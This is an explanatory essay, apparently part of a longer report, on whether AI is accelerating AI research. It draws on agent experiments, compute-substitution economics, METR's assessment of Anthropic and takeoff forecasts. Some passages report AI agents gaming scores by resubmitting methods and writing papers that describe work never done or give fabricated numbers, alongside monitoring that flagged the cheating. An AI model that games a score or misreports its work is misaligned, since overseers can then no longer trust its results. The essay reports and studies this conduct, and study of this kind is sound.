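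AI systems do best on research tasks where a computer can score every attempt. For example, Anthropic asks its models to speed up a piece of code that trains an AI system. In May 2025 its best model made the code run about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 about 52 times. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already made the easy improvements to the code they use every day, so this result doesn't mean that the company can train its own models 52 times as fast.

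In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving people or agreeing with whatever a user believes. The agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own using software tools, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each kind of misbehavior in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, saw the score and tried again. The agents could also read one another's results.

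For each of three to five benchmarks, the test measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result a method closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, closing 64 per cent of one gap and 1 per cent of the other gives √(0.64 × 0.01), or 8 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 32.5 per cent. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

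On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements were partial. For example, two of the runs on excessive agreement closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance.

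For comparison, 28 people with experience of AI safety research contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the best method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

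Another of their results bears more directly on whether AI research has to wait for people. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents still depended on earlier human work, though, because they had read the same human-written literature.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This resembles one step of recursive self-improvement, but Sonnet 5 was improving the model's behaviour, whereas the loop in the mathematical models requires improving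 its ability to do research.

### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference, with $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

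The reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had completed all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

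The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. Instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had another AI review their drafts as they worked, and it never recommended acceptance. They responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

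Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, to check whether their set-up had caused the earlier agent's mistakes. The new agent found a real-world dataset, while the earlier one had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data. But the new agent still made most of the same mistakes, and it used up its budget in just over two days.

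Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. The team discloses that some members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have encouraged the negative result. Still, the AI reviewers rejected the drafts too, so human prejudice probably doesn't explain the low scores. It is harder to know whether other questions or newer models would give the same result.

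In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more models on more questions. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished ways to follow up their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also specified what a successful paper would have to establish, and the agents could read these conditions before they started. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of the papers, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

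The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single item. The strongest agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it. Because GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, its lead over the other models is less certain than the finding that none of the nine agents wrote an acceptable paper. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in their agents' final papers. They had told the main agent to check its assistants' work, and it caught five cases of false or misrepresented results.

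#### Choosing what to study

In these tests, people supplied the questions. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether AI could choose them, an ability researchers often call taste. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments at a time. The models ranked the experiments and predicted their outcomes. Other AI agents then attempted all 415, regardless of rank.

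A panel of AI judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The four larger models averaged about three sound, valuable and new experiments out of five, and the two smaller ones about one. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams. The experiment the models ranked first was the judges' favourite more often than expected by chance, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one they had written down first.

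So the models were better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing which ones to run. Some of the panel's models were also contestants, so the panel may have shared the contestants' blind spots. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller project, in which a coding agent repeatedly chose its own question and completed a paper without human help on the research. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality.

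### Will success on scored tasks carry over?

When an agent's work is scored, it can see that an idea has failed and can't explain the failure away. In open-ended research, the agent has to decide for itself what would count as success, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did worst at this. An agent that practices raising a score gets little practice at noticing that its whole approach is wrong.

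Without a score, mistakes may also go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated alignment research could convince both people and AI systems while containing critical errors, even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. Developers would probably discover an error in research on making AI more capable when they trained a new model and it performed badly, but an error in alignment research might not show up this way. AI could therefore become good at improving its successors' abilities before anyone could trust it to make them safe.

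There are also good reasons to expect success to carry over. Kirgis and colleagues note that if AI reviewers can recognise bad research, developers could train agents to do better by using the reviewers' verdicts as a score. But both papers in their study deserved rejection, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers could tell good research from bad or would have rejected anything. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of AI development is open-ended. If most of it consists of making training faster or raising benchmark scores, agents could speed it up enormously without much taste.

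Agents may also be able to replace taste with many attempts. Suppose one idea in 150 works and an agent picks at random. It will need 150 attempts on average, or 75 hours on one chip if each takes half an hour. A researcher with enough taste to be right one time in ten would need only five hours, but both could finish within a week. If each attempt instead required a week-long training run, the researcher would need ten weeks and the agent nearly three years. The agent could run the attempts in parallel, but only with far more compute. How much taste AI needs therefore depends partly on how much compute is available for experiments.

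### How far research labour can replace compute

If AI companies suddenly had millions of extra researchers but no more chips, the researchers might design better experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for compute. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage eventually limits progress however much labour there is.

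Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their model resembles Jones's, except that research effort F now combines labour with compute:

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ.

Here A is the quality of algorithms, θ sets the pace, φ equals 1 − β in Jones's equation, and λ again allows for duplicated effort. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion driven by software alone requires φ + λ to exceed 1, as in the simpler model. If they are complements, F can't rise above a limit, so φ itself would have to exceed 1. But with φ above 1, progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

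Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they found a σ of 2.58, which means that a company uses about 28 per cent more compute per employee when wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute. At that value, labour and compute would be good substitutes.

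But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as the best models get larger, because researchers may have to test an idea on a model close to the size of the ones they intend to build. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It put σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although σ can't be negative in their model. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

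The two estimates disagree because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but a frontier experiment needs ten times as much of it, the experiment costs five times as much. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Under the first specification, they were apparently buying more compute as it became cheaper, while under the second they were paying more for experiments they couldn't do without.

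The second specification is closer to what sceptics have in mind, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption made the number of frontier experiments a company could run constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

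Even if labour and compute are complements, research could still become much faster before reaching its limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A decade's progress would then take four months, which is fast enough for a hard takeoff. But the limit is very sensitive to σ. If labour and compute start with equal weight in the formula, research effort can increase by a factor of at most 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). That factor is about 30 when σ is 0.83, but only 5 when σ is 0.7 and 2 when it is 0.5. Nobody can yet measure σ accurately enough to choose between these values.

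Researchers also disagree about whether better software relieves the compute shortage. An algorithm that trains the same model with half the compute lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so both inputs to research would grow together and compute would hold progress back much less. Whitfill and Wu's second specification doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that frontier models will use the extra efficiency too, which would make experiments more informative without increasing their number.

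### Testing the bottleneck directly

Because of the same uncertainty, Ho and Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that economists had learned most of what they could from existing data. They showed that whether progress would accelerate depends heavily on the economic model used. From OpenAI's growth since late 2022, they estimated that software efficiency had risen about threefold a year, staff 2.3-fold and compute 3.7-fold. These figures imply slightly less than one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of research inputs, close to the threshold for accelerating progress. But if compute makes two-thirds of the contribution to research and doesn't grow, adding AI researchers brings only a third of that return, well below the threshold.

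Ho and Whitfill proposed several experiments. Researchers could vary training data and algorithms separately to see how much software progress comes from better data. They could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. They could also check whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make most of their discoveries with little compute. A full version of this last test at the frontier would take as much compute as training a frontier model, which few organisations have. One reader of the proposal suggested instead studying what prevents AI from doing the actual work of researchers, much as Kirgis and colleagues later did.

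In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments similar to the last of these proposals. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older type of neural network, multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9.

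Much of the missing progress seems to come from algorithms that are more useful at larger scales. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced a type of network called an LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023, and could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

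This estimate extrapolates a long way, since the largest model trained for the comparison had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and frontier models are vastly larger. But if it is roughly right, some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from developers using more compute. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not count on that effect. They might also overlook the best ideas, because a design that would be a hundred times as efficient at full scale may look only slightly better in a small-scale test. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found did transfer to models up to 4.7 times as large, which is encouraging, but the gap in size between test models and frontier models is much greater.

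The same result can also support the case for a sudden takeoff. The transformer's advantage grew gradually because developers were still adding compute when its inventors published it. If somebody discovered an equally important design today, companies could try it almost at once on the enormous stock of chips they already own, and they might get most of the gain in one step.

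## Measured progress at the AI companies

Small experiments give only limited evidence about what happens inside the companies that train frontier models. If AI were already speeding up research there, models should be improving faster than before. Faster improvement wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because the companies have also been hiring people, buying chips and changing their methods.

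### Public measures of progress

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest public measure of AI capability, the best score rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. Epoch's own trend lines show a rise of about 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025 and about 14 from September 2024 to September 2026. So the best publicly known models have improved at nearly the same rate for two years, while AI companies were handing more and more of their programming to AI.

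Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on the index had already sped up once, becoming about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. In a separate analysis, it looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Three were best described by one straight line for ordinary language models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, had no acceleration. Over the same few months, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more compute to run each model. A change of method can therefore speed up progress even if people are still doing nearly all the research.

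METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models fail half the time, would be a useful second check, but recent values are hard to interpret. In METR's table of January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because the estimate requires enough tasks that the model fails, and few of the tasks are long enough. A handful of results might determine whether the next model's horizon came out at 20 hours or 60. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The horizons therefore don't show whether progress has sped up since the spring.

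A steady index can also hide sudden changes in particular abilities. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. People can solve all of the environments. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, less than six months after the release. Astra achieved that score in the foundation's standard test set-up, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a different set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The gap between that figure and the March score reflects both a better model and a more favourable test.

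The index combines many benchmarks, so a leap on one of them hardly moves it. The leap may also partly reflect how scores depend on ability. If solving an environment took 20 correct decisions in a row, an AI that got each decision right 77 per cent of the time would solve about 0.5 per cent of the environments, while one that was right 97.7 per cent of the time would solve about 63 per cent. That tenfold fall in the error rate is real progress, but it could have happened gradually, with the score staying near zero until errors were fairly rare and then rising quickly. ARC-AGI-3 also had no earlier trend to break, so AI Impacts wouldn't call the leap a discontinuity.

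Someone watching for a takeoff could therefore forecast the index to within a few points and still not foresee an important new ability. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI-3 would instead have wrongly concluded that AI in general was improving at an explosive rate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores appear only when a company releases a model, and they don't show how the company made it. The closest outside look at that process so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October.

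METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmark scores, algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

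| Estimate | Pace after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

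At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic made roughly two years' progress in one. That would be a big change, and most of the METR staff who worked on the project came to believe it had happened, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends heavily on compute, so something else would have had to grow very fast.

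The figure for all developers is much lower. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also says it might be overestimating Anthropic's acceleration, and one reason it gives is the company's unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the field even if the field as a whole isn't accelerating.

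#### A steeper line or a single jump

Much of the evidence for a steeper trend comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. These models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise kept to their earlier rate. One could still argue this from the public models alone, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

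Before METR's report came out, Todd cautioned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point. An unusually large increase in training compute might explain it, and Anthropic might not be able to repeat that. METR now says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

A mixture of the two is still possible. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data also fit a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. The user expected a result like this from the start, and a chart with so few points fits several explanations. Which one is right matters because, if part of the gain came from Mythos being a new and larger kind of model, a straight line drawn from before Mythos to October 2026 would overstate how fast Anthropic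 is improving now.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It reasons partly by elimination. Besides compute, it considered a burst of hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, which, in Rodriguez's summary (*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*), could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR therefore thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

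An argument from elimination depends on a complete list of alternatives, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. The unredacted part is mostly evidence about how much faster Anthropic's staff can work.

That speed-up would have to be large. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report. Effective compute rises with training compute and with better algorithms. Since training compute wasn't growing faster than before, algorithms had to supply all the extra progress. If compute and algorithms had each been contributing one unit a year, algorithms would now have to contribute three to double the total from two to four. If algorithms had been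 contributing twice as much as compute, their contribution would have to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold rise.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally and that research output depends on their product, as in a Cobb–Douglas production function. If compute for experiments stays on its old path, research labour must then grow by the square of the gain in algorithms, a factor of four to nine.

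The required speed-up also increases over time, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. As a simplified example, if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, and the research workforce doubles every year, then efficiency doubles once a year without AI. To make it double twice a year, AI has to multiply the workforce's output by two at the start, by four after one year and by eight after two. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers might now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI, although she says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

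Anthropic's staff report something close to this. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The agreement is only limited evidence that either figure is right, because Cotra's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its question framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

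Another way to measure progress is to look at records of output instead of asking people. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what an eightfold increase would imply for research as a whole. He assumed that a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025, and under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, or writes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the eightfold increase is worth much less. Even if Kwa is right, his result only sets a minimum, and that minimum is far below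 a tenfold increase.

#### Research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In this category, which Anthropic labels AL4, people still supervise Claude's work. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months may have the same explanation as the rise on ARC-AGI-3. A project counts towards the total only once Claude's part is large enough for "leads". If Claude takes on slightly more of every project each month, many projects could cross that line at around the same time, even though no single project changed abruptly. The figure also doesn't measure speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the work but takes as long over it as people did, progress won't accelerate. Anthropic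 told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and only to a small extent by contributing on its own.

### Did Anthropic contradict METR?

Anthropic had given a seemingly different account in August, two months before METR published its estimate. In its risk report that month, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In September, it again said that it saw no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

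A twofold speedup matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has an early-warning level for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches this level when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

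Whether the statements conflict depends partly on what has to double. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then by simple division AI alone would have raised progress to 1.8 times the old rate. The company could truthfully say that AI had not doubled its rate of progress, while an outsider could truthfully say that the overall rate had doubled and that AI was the main reason. Cotra reads the policy in the second way and concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

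The August report also covered Anthropic's models at an earlier date, 15 July, while METR's estimate was as of October. By then, Anthropic had trained at least two more unreleased models.

Neither explanation fully resolves the disagreement. Anthropic had also written a private version of the August report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but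 thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR's own interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a statement about its central estimate, but it conveyed more confidence than the private version. By early November, the company had changed its position, writing in the registration document for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

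### Why some observers are unconvinced

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, but he doubts that the process will run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. That gap is much wider than the one Cunningham and colleagues found with their calibrated threshold, and it makes a near-term intelligence explosion look unlikely. Naam allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

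He argues in part that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing down. In Cotra's calculation, too, the speed-up must keep growing to hold the new pace, but she thinks each improvement in AI could supply the extra labour that the next one requires. They disagree more about how quickly AI can overcome diminishing returns to research than about whether research has them.

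His other main argument is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, because they need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and few real tasks are like that. After more data came out, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared internal records from OpenAI and Google with popular forecasts of how long a task AI can complete. He found that the tasks AI completed in real work were much shorter than either the forecasts or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The gap was also widening at OpenAI, where the length of real task that AI could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than either predicted.

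This is an important objection to forecasts that treat a 16-hour horizon on a benchmark as though AI could do 16 hours of anybody's work. But it doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because OpenAI's and Google's records don't show how fast Anthropic is moving, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data. The objection and METR's finding could both be true, because METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. The question for a takeoff is then how much of AI research consists of such tasks. The agents' uneven performance on scored and open-ended research left the same question undecided.

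METR says its estimate could be too high because the index focuses on checkable tasks. It says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, more automation could speed up progress again, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR saw no strong sign of diminishing returns. It also found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments over the next 12 months. The finding on bottlenecks would count heavily against Naam if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also isn't confident in its assessment of bottlenecks, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

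#### The redactions

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material affected its findings. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic left METR's main conclusions intact but cut more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Brinsa complains that the public got the conclusions without the evidence.

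METR acknowledges that outsiders can't judge the evidence themselves and have to rely on its judgement far more than they should on a question this important. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and even some researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen all the evidence were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding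 up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

His argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It is weaker for evidence that would help outsiders judge the 80 per cent figure without teaching a rival anything, such as how much METR's staff disagreed about it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was of that kind. Anthropic also had a financial interest in how the report looked, because it was preparing what might be the largest share sale ever. Rapid progress could attract investors, but a crossed safety threshold might worry them, so it isn't clear how that interest would have affected the report.

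The public can still check part of the case, because METR published the AECI scores, including those of the unreleased models. A forum user used them to try other trend lines. No similar data is public for checking the attribution to AI.

### From faster research to a takeoff

Even if METR is right about the pace and its cause, a twofold speed-up is not a hard takeoff, because a decade's progress at the old rate would still take five years. It isn't self-sustaining acceleration either, because Anthropic was adding chips and people throughout. To test directly for self-sustaining acceleration, a company would have to hold its compute and staff constant and see whether progress kept speeding up, which no company competing for the lead is likely to do.

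Whether an explosion follows depends on whether the pace keeps rising. METR's main result compares a straight trend before October 2025 with a steeper one after it. If Anthropic continues along the steeper line, AI will have sped up progress without setting off an explosion. The trend might also steepen again as Claude moves from assisting researchers to replacing them, or flatten if the remaining human work becomes a bottleneck. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Past scores can't show how much difference that will make, because people were still directing the work at the time.

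Company records also take time to collect and interpret. METR had a year of data after the trend changed, and its 95 per cent interval still runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The assessment lasted 11 weeks. If the speed of progress began to double every few months, a similar investigation might not measure the first doubling accurately until the second had begun. More frequent internal measurements would shorten the delay, but Anthropic already makes many, and its researchers remain unsure how to fit the evidence together.

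## Forecasts and surveys of takeoff speed

If researchers inside Anthropic can't agree on how to interpret its records, outsiders who forecast a takeoff have to rely heavily on judgement. Many published forecasts also give only a date by which AI will reach some level, such as doing any job as well as a person, and not how fast it will improve after that. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 might think it will take another 30 days or another 30 years to go far beyond human ability.

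### Cotra's yardstick

Even people who don't worry much about AI destroying humanity now often expect AGI within ten years. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects they aren't more worried because they expect AI to take far longer to transform the physical world. She finds the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" too loosely defined to measure a takeoff, so she suggests looking at physical technology instead.

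Her baseline is the average pace of discovery and improvement over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at that pace would fit into one calendar year if, in 2028, AI became able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields.

On what Cotra calls the classic fast view, AI that has automated AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months. It then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only once machines have taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. The world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and believe AI will make research modestly faster or just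 stop it from slowing down. In one version, from an economics blog she links to, AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth. For an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, that would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to 28.

How much AI speeds up technological progress largely determines whether a lead in AI would give one country a decisive strategic advantage. A country six months ahead would have a five-year lead in weapons if AI fit ten years of progress into one, and a 200-year lead if it fit 400 years into one.

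The yardstick is less useful for spotting a takeoff early. On the fast view, physical technology hardly improves while the software is taking off, so the number could stay near one until AI was already far beyond human ability. Cotra also notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something relatively mild by it. They therefore date the start of takeoff earlier, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

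### Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project

According to one participant in an online discussion of the 2021 debate, Christiano gave a 70 per cent chance of a soft takeoff and a 30 per cent chance of a hard one, while Kokotajlo gave the reverse. People may have been using different definitions, however. One person in the thread was using an intuitive definition, and would have put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 85 per cent under Christiano's definition, which is based on economic output.

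Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A few months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028.

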